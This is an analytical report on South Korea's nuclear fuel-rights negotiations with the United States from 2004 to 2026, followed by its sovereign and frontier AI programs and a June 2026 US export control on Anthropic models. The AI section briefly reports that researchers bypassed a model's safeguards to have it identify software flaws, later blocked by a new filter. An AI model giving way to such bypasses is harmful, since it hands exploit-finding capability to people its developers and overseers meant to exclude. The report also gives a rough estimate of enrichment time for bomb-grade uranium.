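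That plan lost much of its purpose in mid-November, when Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to extend a suspension of its enrichment work. In *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, Porter (2009) writes that Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the South Koreans that Washington would accept their explanation. Porter gives no source for the remark, but it fits the sequence of events. ElBaradei included the enrichment in his report, although, according to a Washington Post story that Porter cites, South Korean officials had pressed him to leave it out and threatened to undermine his re-election.

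Porter sees a double standard because South Korea and Iran had committed similar violations. Both had secretly enriched uranium with lasers and made false statements to inspectors. Iran had used more uranium metal, 8 kilograms compared with South Korea's 3.5, but South Korea had enriched its uranium further. Linzer put Iran's best laser result at about 15 percent. Yet in the same month that the Board closed its discussion of South Korea, ElBaradei told it that Iran's "past pattern of concealment" had created a "confidence deficit" and that verification there would take longer than usual.

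Porter goes too far in claiming that the 77 percent peak could only mean an interest in weapons. Lasers can produce a high peak in a very small sample, and the average was 10 percent. Iran was also building large numbers of centrifuges, and Goldschmidt saw no grounds for concluding that South Korea had a systematic policy of evasion. These differences justified more suspicion of Iran than of South Korea.

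They did not justify different legal treatment of similar reporting failures, and on this point the critics have a better argument. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. Goldschmidt considered that decision correct but complained that Iran had been able to exploit the Board's inconsistency. In 2009 he was still urging the Board to adopt a late finding on South Korea and send it to the Security Council for information only.

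South Koreans also complained of unequal treatment, comparing themselves with Japan as they had in 1975. In *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, Cheon objected to American press reports of "rogue scientists" and to the suspicions that Japanese officials voiced. He pointed out that in 2003 Japan's reprocessing records had shown a discrepancy of 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 25 significant quantities. But Japan's discrepancy was in a declared program, while South Korea had hidden its experiments.

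### The IAEA's later conclusion

The IAEA kept investigating after the Board's decision. Its annual safeguards report for 2007, issued in June 2008, found no sign that South Korea had diverted declared nuclear material or had any undeclared material or activities, and concluded that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved* reported that this ended the four-year investigation, just as Seoul was preparing to ask Washington for more freedom to treat spent fuel.

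According to Na (2008), in *IAEA Confirms Korea Uses Atomic Energy Peacefully*, South Korean officials presented the result as confirmation that the country had not engaged in "any questionable nuclear activities". This overstated the IAEA's conclusion, which cleared South Korea's current program but did not withdraw the finding that KAERI's scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it.

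## The 2015 agreement and the reopened question of enrichment, 2010 to 2026

In October 2010, two years after the IAEA closed its inquiry into KAERI's undeclared experiments, South Korea began negotiating a new nuclear agreement with the United States. The existing agreement, which gave the United States its control over South Korea's used fuel, was due to expire in March 2014.

### What the 1974 agreement allowed

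The "1974 agreement" dates from November 1972, and the two governments signed an amendment to it on 15 May 1974. The amendment lengthened its term from 30 years to 41, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) in *米韓原子力協力協定について*. The signing came three days before India's nuclear test and two months before the American ambassador first cabled his suspicions about Seoul. These dates make it unlikely that the amendment resulted from American concern about Park's weapons program, which is how Orta (2026) explains it in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*.

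Under its *Agreement for Cooperation* with South Korea, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium for a list of South Korean power reactors, up to a net total of 12,900 kilograms of uranium-235. South Korea promised not to use any of it for weapons or any other military purpose. It could reprocess American-supplied fuel only in "facilities acceptable to both Parties", and only after both governments determined that safeguards would work there.

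That last condition, read literally, is a technical question about inspections. Washington turned it into a veto by never agreeing to the determination, as JAEA notes. This may partly explain why Lodal and Elliott privately called the American reading of the agreement "tortured" in 1975. The veto was easy to maintain because the United States never had to prove that a plant was dangerous.

Unlike Japan's agreement with the United States, South Korea's did not renew automatically. American law also required a new text because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 had added conditions that older agreements did not meet, as Kim and Hibbs (2015) explain in *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means*. If the negotiators failed, the two countries would lose the legal basis for their nuclear trade.

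### What each side wanted

Seoul wanted advance consent, meaning one-time permission to enrich or reprocess across a whole program, instead of case by case. President Park Geun-hye, Park Chung-hee's daughter, who took office in 2013, wanted to relieve the shortage of storage for used fuel, secure a reliable supply of enriched uranium, and help South Korean firms sell reactors abroad. South Korea had won a $20 billion contract in the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and a reactor supplier that can also offer fuel has an advantage.

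KAERI favoured pyroprocessing, an electrochemical method, for the used fuel. Operators first turn the oxide fuel into metal in molten salt (electroreduction). They then pass a current through the salt to draw off most of the uranium, and collect the plutonium together with other heavy elements. Supporters argue that this mixture would make poor bomb material. The George W. Bush administration nonetheless decided that pyroprocessing counted as reprocessing, because operators could modify the equipment to produce weapons-grade plutonium.

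Washington did not want enrichment or reprocessing to spread to any more countries. Kim and Hibbs write that American officials worried that consent for Seoul would make it harder to refuse the next country that asked, though they did not expect South Korea itself to build a bomb, since the United States was committed to defending it. Washington also wanted to preserve the 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced both technologies. North Korea had been violating it for years, but Washington hoped to hold the North to it if talks resumed.

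These objections differed from those of 1975, when American officials believed that the president of South Korea had ordered a weapons program. The restriction remained after they stopped believing this.

By October 2013 the negotiators had settled many secondary issues but not the central one. Robert Einhorn, formerly the lead American negotiator, acknowledged in a speech published as the Asan Institute's *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2013) that some observers were predicting a "train wreck". He described the American position on enrichment and reprocessing as "not now" rather than "no, never". The governments extended the old agreement by two years, to March 2016.

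### What the 2015 agreement says

The two governments signed the new agreement on 15 June 2015, and it took effect on 25 November. Its controls cover "US-obligated" material, which includes uranium that the United States supplied and fuel used in American-supplied reactors.

| Activity | Rule for US-obligated material |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium to below 20 percent in South Korea | Needs a further written agreement, reached through a joint commission |
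| Reprocessing or full pyroprocessing in South Korea | No consent yet; a decision could follow a joint study |
| Electroreduction, the first step of pyroprocessing | Allowed as research |
| Sending used fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing | Advance consent |
| Bringing the recovered plutonium back | Consent, if both governments agree in writing on its form and protection |
| Any military use | Forbidden |

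The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched. The agreement's limit therefore keeps a South Korean plant to low-enriched uranium, but the same machines could enrich further if a later government ignored the limit. Electroreduction was a fairly safe concession because it does not separate plutonium.

The permission for foreign reprocessing was new. Burnie (2015), in *United States grants advance consents rights to Korea for overseas reprocessing*, notes that the old agreement had effectively blocked such contracts for four decades, although European companies wanted them. He expected any plutonium to return as mixed-oxide fuel, after a further American review. Taiwan had recently received similar permission but could not take its plutonium back. South Korea had no plans to use the permission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic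 of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

A High-Level Bilateral Commission, led by the American deputy energy secretary and a South Korean vice foreign minister, was to discuss used fuel, fuel supply, exports and nuclear security. In 2011, KAERI and American laboratories had begun a ten-year study of pyroprocessing and other ways to manage used fuel, and the commission would also consider its results. If they were favourable, the governments could negotiate advance consent. The US energy secretary would have the final say on whether advance consent significantly increased the risk of proliferation.

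The agreement lasts 20 years, with one automatic five-year extension. American agreements usually run for about 30 years. Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, said Seoul had suggested the shorter term, citing the pace of technological change. The shorter term also gave South Korea an earlier chance to ask again.

Countryman defended the agreement at a hearing in October 2015, printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement in South Korea* (2019). Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman, thought the agreement's "pathways" to consent amounted to a half-promise. He argued that South Korea would spend money on the early steps, and that a later American administration would seem to be acting in bad faith if it refused the rest. Countryman answered that the United States had promised nothing, and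 that if South Korea's president believed otherwise, "she has been badly briefed". He said Washington was helping with pyroprocessing research because South Korea would otherwise do it alone, and the Americans would know less about it.

The text gave no consent, as Countryman said, but Corker was right about South Korean expectations. He quoted a *Korea Herald* headline announcing that the agreement opened the door to enrichment and reprocessing.

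### Japan's advance consent

South Koreans measured the result against Japan's agreement, as they had done in 1975. Japan began reprocessing in 1977 in a plant based on French technology. After years of negotiation, Washington gave it advance consent in a 1987 agreement, and in return Japan accepted wider controls and demanding transparency rules. When South Korea signed its new agreement, Japan was the only country without nuclear weapons that had both the technology and international permission for commercial reprocessing, according to AFP's *S. Korea, US strike new civil nuclear deal* (2015).

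American officials attributed the difference to Japan's good record, the strict controls it had accepted, and its lack of a border with North Korea. South Korea's record included the experiments disclosed in 2004, although the IAEA had since cleared its current program.

Countryman told the senators that a small number of states had developed enrichment or reprocessing without American technology, and that American agreements recognised what they already had. By that rule, Japan received permission partly because it had a plant. South Korea had given up its French plant in 1976 under American pressure, so it had none when it negotiated 35 years later. Through the cancellation, Seoul lost a training facility and also a place in the group that Washington later treated more generously.

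Corker thought Seoul's main motive was to have what its neighbours had. Countryman said equality with Japan was never an explicit South Korean demand, though both teams knew the public would make the comparison.

Seoul gained a good deal from the new agreement. The old one had imposed obligations almost entirely on South Korea, while the new one gave each government a say over what the other did with the material it supplied. This suited South Korea's nuclear industry, which by then made reactor parts the United States could no longer produce. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, an APLN policy brief by South Korea's chief negotiator, Park Ro-byug, also lists guarantees of fuel in an emergency and cooperation in fifteen technical fields among the gains. But South Korea still could not enrich uranium or separate plutonium at home from the material the agreement covered.

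### Ten years without a decision

Nothing came of the pathways. The commission met in 2016, 2017 and 2018 and then stopped. Orta attributes the halt partly to a dispute between the American company Westinghouse and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned reactor operator, over who owned the technology in South Korean reactor designs. The joint study reached its tenth year in 2021, and South Korea's science ministry reported that the study's findings on pyroprocessing were largely inconclusive and that more research was needed.

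Washington did not have to refuse anything, because consent required a favourable study, a working commission and a written agreement, and South Korea had none of these.

Meanwhile, one of the strongest American arguments weakened. Countryman had told the Senate that "the market works", because the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. Russia, the largest seller of enriched uranium, invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian uranium into the United States. Orta reports that Russia supplied 45 percent of South Korea's enriched uranium imports in 2024. She lists Canada and Australia as the next largest suppliers, but neither has a commercial enrichment plant, so the figures probably include unenriched uranium. South Korea still depends on foreign enrichment, because it has no enrichment plant and its 26 reactors supply nearly 30 percent of its electricity.

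American policy at home was changing too. President Donald Trump's second administration wanted to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and was supporting companies that planned to reprocess used fuel. One of them, Oklo, announced in September 2025 that it would build a $1.68 billion recycling plant in Tennessee. American officials could no longer tell Seoul that the United States itself did without reprocessing.

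### The wording of the 2025 fact sheet

Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 29 October 2025. The result was the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), published on 13 November. Its sentence on enrichment and reprocessing opens with two conditions, making American support "consistent with the bilateral 123 agreement" and also "subject to U.S. legal requirements". Washington then "supports the process that will lead to the ROK’s civil uranium enrichment", and to "spent fuel reprocessing for peaceful uses". (ROK stands for the Republic of Korea.)

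The words "will lead to" go further than the 2015 agreement, which referred only to a possible decision. But Washington supported a process without giving consent, and the opening conditions leave the 2015 rules in place, including the requirement for a written agreement.

The statement on submarines is more definite. The United States "has given approval for the ROK to build nuclear-powered attack submarines" and will work with Seoul on the project's requirements, "including avenues to source fuel". But the legal obstacle is also greater. Article 13 of the 2015 agreement forbids any military use of the material and equipment it covers, so the two governments would need a separate agreement for submarine fuel. South Korea would also need an arrangement with the IAEA for material that leaves normal inspection.

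In the fact sheet, South Korea committed to put $150 billion into shipbuilding and $200 billion into other investments, and to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. The United States reaffirmed its promise to defend South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

Wi Sung-lac, Lee's national security adviser, said Seoul had received "broad consent" and that "the direction has been set", The Asia Business Daily reported. He added that further talks would determine how far the two governments changed the agreement. His account was fair, though "broad consent" overstated how firm the American commitment was.

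### The 2026 talks

Opposition in Washington appeared before the formal talks began. On 30 January 2026 four Democratic senators, including Edward Markey, wrote to Trump about their concerns. Markey had told Countryman in 2015 that pyroprocessing had not been ruled out.

Formal negotiations on carrying out the fact sheet began in Seoul on 2 June, seven months after the summit. Allison Hooker, the American under secretary of state for political affairs, and Park Yoon-joo, the South Korean first vice foreign minister, led the delegations, according to Park Ji-won (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*. By the middle of July, the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were in difficulty. Everyone had expected them to be hard, but progress was much slower than foreseen, the South Korean diplomatic correspondent Yoo Shin-mo (2026) reported in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰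 회복이 관건*. According to the headline, restoring trust was the key.

Later that month the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that opened a path to enriching uranium there, though the country has no nuclear power stations. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that the deal had exposed an inconsistency in American policy. By the end of July Seoul was asking for the same right to enrich, as Noude (2026) reported in *Nucléaire : Séoul veut le même droit d'enrichir l'uranium que l'Arabie saoudite*.

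Corker had worried in 2015 that concessions to South Korea would make it harder to refuse Saudi Arabia. Instead, Saudi Arabia got its concession first, and South Korea cited it. The Saudi concession may also affect the United Arab Emirates, which renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 but can ask for changes to its agreement if another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons gets better terms.

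South Korea could not rely on the Saudi precedent for long. On 23 July, one day after the signing, Trump said the deal would depend on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, which it had long resisted. If he meant it, enrichment was a reward for a diplomatic concession, and Seoul had nothing comparable to offer.

South Korea did have a nuclear industry that the United States needed. The Korean company Doosan Enerbility supplied steam generators for the two most recent large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Doosan and Hyundai have also joined a plan to build four reactors in Texas. *한미 간 상호보완적 원자력 협정 개정 방안* (Shim 2025), a paper for the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, recommended using this industrial strength as leverage in South Korea's trade talks with the United States. It separately called for revising the nuclear agreement to keep the industry sustainable.

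On 29 October 2026 an American official visiting Seoul said it was almost mandatory for Korean companies to take part in the American nuclear expansion, and that the existing 123 agreement did not prevent this (Park Ji-won, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). Washington could therefore have South Korean help without changing the rules. South Korean firms want the contracts too, so holding them back would be expensive for Seoul.

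The official mentioned that the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity to supply reactors at home and abroad. KHNP already has a ten-year contract to buy enriched uranium from the American company Centrus, and the Export-Import Bank has announced up to $1.8 billion for South Korean operators to buy from another American supplier. Washington threatened to withhold the same bank's credits in 1975. American companies would gain a large customer if South Korea kept buying fuel, but they might face a new competitor if it built an enrichment plant.

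In September Seoul was still seeking American support. Park Yoon-joo asked a delegation from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, to help build it among academics and policy specialists, and they discussed revising the agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance* (2026). As of late October, South Korea had not received permission to enrich or reprocess American-obligated material at home.

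### Energy security or a weapons option

The case for lifting the restrictions is stronger for enrichment than for reprocessing. South Korea has 26 reactors and no enrichment plant, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to want one, especially since its largest supplier is Russia. But it could instead secure its supply by building stocks, signing long contracts or buying a share in an American plant, and KHNP has already explored investing in Centrus.

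South Korea's main argument for reprocessing is that it is running out of space for used fuel. The Asan Institute calls reprocessing arguably the only realistic solution and expects storage at the Kori plant to be full in 2026. The projected dates have changed over time. In 2015 Burnie cited a South Korean projection that the pools at Yonggwang, now called Hanbit, would fill in 2024 and those at Kori in 2028. In September 2025 KHNP told the National Assembly that storage at both sites would be full by the early 2030s.

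The storage shortage is real, but a reprocessing plant could hardly be ready in time to relieve it. Dry casks, which are sealed containers that hold older fuel above ground, could be ready in time. KHNP hopes to have regulatory approval for a South Korean cask design by 2027. Reprocessing would also leave radioactive waste for which the country has no permanent site, and the law passed in 2025 does not require one until 2060.

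Supporters of revision also say that the 1992 declaration is dead, since North Korea enriches uranium, reprocesses fuel and has nuclear weapons. It is hard to see what South Korea still gains by complying. Washington used to defend the declaration on the grounds that it might one day bind the North again, but that has become much less plausible.

Critics fear that a civil plant would give South Korea a quick route to a weapon. Fuelling one large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 units of separative work a year, and making 30 kilograms of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 6,900. A plant that could supply a single reactor could therefore do the work for one or two bombs in about 25 days:

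6,900 ÷ 100,000 × 365 days = 25 days

Starting with uranium enriched to 3 percent would cut the work to about 2,500 units, or nine days. The operators would first have to rearrange the centrifuges and remove or deceive the inspectors, so the real time would be longer. But a plant that could fuel all 26 reactors would be more than 20 times as large. Any country that makes its own reactor fuel, including Japan and Germany, has this capacity, so the danger depends mainly on what its government might want.

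Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025) reports that Wi said nobody in the government was considering enrichment or reprocessing for anything but economic purposes. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* argues that the plants would give South Korea the means to make bomb material at a time when Seoul was debating whether to have its own deterrent.

Public opinion gives that concern some weight. South Korean surveys in the years up to 2025 regularly found around 70 percent of respondents in favour of an independent nuclear arsenal. Support fell sharply when the questions mentioned sanctions or damage to the alliance, so many respondents seem to want a bomb only if the consequences are mild. Park Chung-hee's staff had also expected mild consequences, since they thought Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean bomb.

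The polls make the Lee government's assurances less useful to Washington, because an enrichment plant would operate for decades under presidents who might respond to those voters differently. They do not show that his government is hiding a weapons plan. Asking for enrichment and submarine fuel in the same negotiation also makes civil and military motives harder to tell apart. South Korea could best persuade the sceptics by keeping the two requests separate, or by accepting foreign ownership or joint management of the enrichment plant.

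### How long the restrictions have lasted

American restrictions on South Korean reprocessing have lasted for half a century, through Park's death, the end of military rule, the end of the Cold War and North Korea's first nuclear test. Washington's reasons changed from suspicion of one leader to a general rule about the spread of technology. Such a rule is harder for an ally to escape, because good behaviour alone does not earn an exemption.

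The expiry of the old agreement gave Seoul a chance to reopen the question of enrichment, but did not automatically loosen the terms. By then American law required the United States to have a right of consent over enrichment as well as reprocessing. The negotiators could postpone the decision, which suited Washington better than it suited Seoul.

The restriction also depends on South Korea's choices, and its governments have so far preferred to ask permission. The American right of consent covers obligated material, so the agreement might allow South Korea to enrich uranium from another country in a plant with no American parts. South Korea would still need a supplier or its own centrifuges, and it would have to abandon the 1992 declaration. The United States would probably treat this as a breach of trust even if it did not violate the agreement, and fuel from the plant would come under American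 control once South Korea loaded it into an American-supplied reactor.

Washington has more to lose by refusing South Korea now than it did in 1975. Back then it could punish Seoul by withholding reactors and loans that South Korea needed, while a similar break today would also delay American reactors and put South Korean investment at risk. This leverage has helped Seoul obtain more favourable wording in a fact sheet, but South Korea does not yet have an enrichment plant. Unless the two governments agree on a new one, the 2015 agreement will run until November 2035, or 2040 with its automatic extension.

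## South Korea's frontier AI program and American leverage over it, 2025 to 2026

In 2026, Seoul was asking Washington for permission to enrich uranium and paying South Korean companies to build large AI models. It needed no American permission for the models, but the companies trained them on American chips.

South Korea's government started its national foundation model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt for particular jobs. The government wanted sovereign AI, meaning AI models and computing capacity that a state or its own firms control. The project's target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

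### The competition for a national model

The science ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate some after each round until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then added a startup, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place, but dropped it in August. That left teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

The ministry scored the August round out of 100, with 40 points for standard tests called benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' ratings. According to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026), the four teams averaged 22.5 points on the benchmarks. That is 56 percent of the available points, compared with 82 percent from the experts and 70 percent from users.

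The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, is a better guide than these points to how close the models came to the 95 percent target. The ministry said that all four models scored above 31 on it. Motif 3 scored 47, which ranked it tenth among models worldwide and first among those from outside the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif because it did less well on usability and practical application.

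Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. But the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted that month that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". By late September, his ministry was reportedly reviewing whether to hold the last round.

Bae decided to continue the project with a more modest goal. In October he told the National Assembly that it should bring South Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use around the world, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and adapt them. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the ministry expected to choose the two finalists in February 2027.

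### What the June 2026 export control did

By then South Korea had briefly lost access to one of the most capable American models. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Only vetted organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing. In early June Anthropic admitted a few South Korean organisations, including the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026).

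On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter made no exception for allies.

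The US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, as the company explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later explained how the control ended.

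| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Shut down for all users | Shut down for all users |
| 26 June | Still shut down | Licence requirement lifted for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the control | Commerce withdraws the control |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Restored, with Anthropic still working to readmit foreign partners |

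According to Mayer Brown, the letter was the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

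Anthropic and the US government give different reasons for the order. Anthropic traces it to a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The company says several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

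According to Financial News' *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model involve a South* (2026), the Washington Post reported that U.S. officials had considered export controls after learning that Anthropic had given more organisations early access to Mythos than the government had approved. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company. The Post's sources were two unnamed White House officials, who said the administration had been considering controls for weeks. If South Korean organisations received access only in June, their use of the model cannot have prompted that review, though Anthropic's plan to give them access might have contributed to it.

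Semafor reported concerns that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. The South Korean carriers denied any involvement. SK Telecom said it had no connection with China in the matter, while KT and LG Uplus said they had nothing unusual to report (서, 2026, *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"*).

Lutnick withdrew the control after what he called an evaluation of the two models' current "diversion risks," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

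American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos, and South Korea did not get it back automatically. 안 (2026) reports in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나* that, as of 1 July, the South Korean government and the companies in Glasswing had heard nothing beyond Anthropic's public announcement.

### How Seoul reacted

The South Korean government responded cautiously at first. The science ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing possible responses, with the Office of National Security coordinating. SK Telecom stayed in touch with Anthropic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. Anthropic opened a Seoul office on 17 June, while both models were still shut down. DigitalToday's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test as export controls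 seen easing* quotes Chris Chaoui, Anthropic's head of international business, as expecting a solution within days.

In July, after the control had ended, Bae announced that South Korea would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that developers would train existing South Korean models on security data. The plan was a limited response to the loss of Mythos, a tool for finding software flaws.

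Ha Jung-woo, who became vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council in August, warned at his first press conference that controls on the best models could return at any time. "Disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities," he said (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Bae argued that South Korea needed its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations while the United States and China competed.

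Fear of losing access explains the timing of the new plans better than it explains the whole policy. The foundation model project was already a year old when the Commerce Department sent its letter. Ryu also gave a different reason for spending more, saying that the Mythos preview in April had shown how far ahead the leading companies had moved. The June control then gave officials a concrete example of the danger of losing access. It lasted only 18 days, but the US government had imposed it without warning.

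### The frontier program planned for 2027

In September the science ministry asked for 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in the 2027 budget for a separate frontier model program. That was half of its proposed AI budget, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The ministry planned to start the program in March 2027.

The government would buy shares instead of giving grants, so the public could receive part of any profit. It was considering a special company to bring together the country's best model developers, and it would require the firms involved to match its investment. Ryu said the companies in the existing competition had recommended this approach because they thought reaching the frontier required pooling resources.

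Of the 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models. The other 800 billion is for training data. The chip budget works out to 390 million won, or roughly $290,000, per GPU, so it presumably covers servers and networking as well. By comparison, the ministry had raised its support for the foundation model teams to about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026.

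Officials have described the program's rivals in different ways. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) names the leading Chinese open-source models as the competition. The September budget request described a model on a par with global frontier models, and Ryu said the choice had been between a mid-tier model and one that could compete with the world's best. Matching the Chinese models would be easier than matching the best American ones, which Artificial Analysis and others have generally ranked higher, but it would leave South Korea without a full substitute for a model like Mythos.

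A weaker South Korean model could still be useful. If Washington cut off access again, South Korean agencies and companies would have a model that no foreign government could withdraw. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, thought it would be extremely difficult for domestic models to replace the leading ones. He saw the existing project mainly as a way to develop the country's AI industry.

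Critics also questioned the need for two programs. Lee Seong-yeob, another Korea University professor, said that companies and public agencies would probably choose a successful frontier model over the national foundation model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asked the government to define its goal and timetable, because next year's frontier will differ from today's.

### What the United States could withhold

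The frontier program would make South Korea less dependent on American models but more dependent on American chips. About 83 percent of the government's planned investment is for Nvidia GPUs, and Washington could block their export. Upstage has worked with the South Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, but the government does not plan to build the frontier program on South Korean chips.

For now, American chip rules do not obstruct the purchase. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited exports to most of the world, but it largely exempted South Korea and 17 other close partners, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. An older licence requirement still applies to countries under an American arms embargo, to Macau, and to companies headquartered in those places, even when they operate elsewhere, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements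 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. South Korea is not on the embargo list.

U.S. export rules aimed at China can hurt South Korean firms. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, greatly cut back a fast-track procedure for chips that approved companies package and test. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change also affects Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging firms.

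Washington can cut off access to a model much faster than it can weaken a program that already has its chips. The June letter took effect the day Anthropic received it. GPUs already in South Korean data centres would keep working if Washington stopped new exports, although the country would have trouble adding to or replacing them. American leverage over the frontier program is therefore greatest before Nvidia delivers the chips.

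Renting chips would leave South Korea more exposed to American pressure than owning them. A developer that trains a model in an American company's cloud relies on remote access, which Commerce treated as an export in its June letter. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to many other cloud services, though it thought Commerce might have meant to address only the models' ability to support cyberattacks. A writer on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers it unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

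The Trump administration has kept the option of restricting other models. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at the government's request (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In an executive order of 2 June, Trump had asked developers to voluntarily show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow that procedure. He was warning American companies, but a delayed or restricted release would also affect their South Korean customers.

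Washington also has leverage outside technology. In September 2026 a South Korean lawmaker said that Washington was pressing Seoul to invest more than the $350 billion it had promised in 2025, according to a headline in The Korea Herald. The United States could bring chips or model access into that bargaining, and it could also invoke the security guarantee. None of the accounts of the June control connects it with trade, investment or the alliance.

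### American sales to South Korea

American policy has mostly encouraged allies to buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems, including chips, models and applications, so that other countries would build on American technology instead of Chinese technology. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. This was 26 times as many as the frontier program would buy, but Nvidia still needs the American government's permission to export them. Nvidia announced more partnerships with South Korean firms during a visit by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in June 2026, according to DigitalToday.

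The June control worked against this sales policy by shutting foreign customers out of the best American models, which gave South Korean officials a reason to pay for an alternative. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered from losing access. But the alternative South Korea chose would bring Nvidia a large order, so the frontier program partly serves the American aim of selling chips.

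The accounts of the June control and the reporting on the two South Korean programs do not mention any American objection to South Korea building its own models. American officials could have objected privately, and the frontier program was still only a plan in late 2026. But in public they expressed concern about who could use American models, not about whether an ally should develop its own.

### Memory chips and Chinese models

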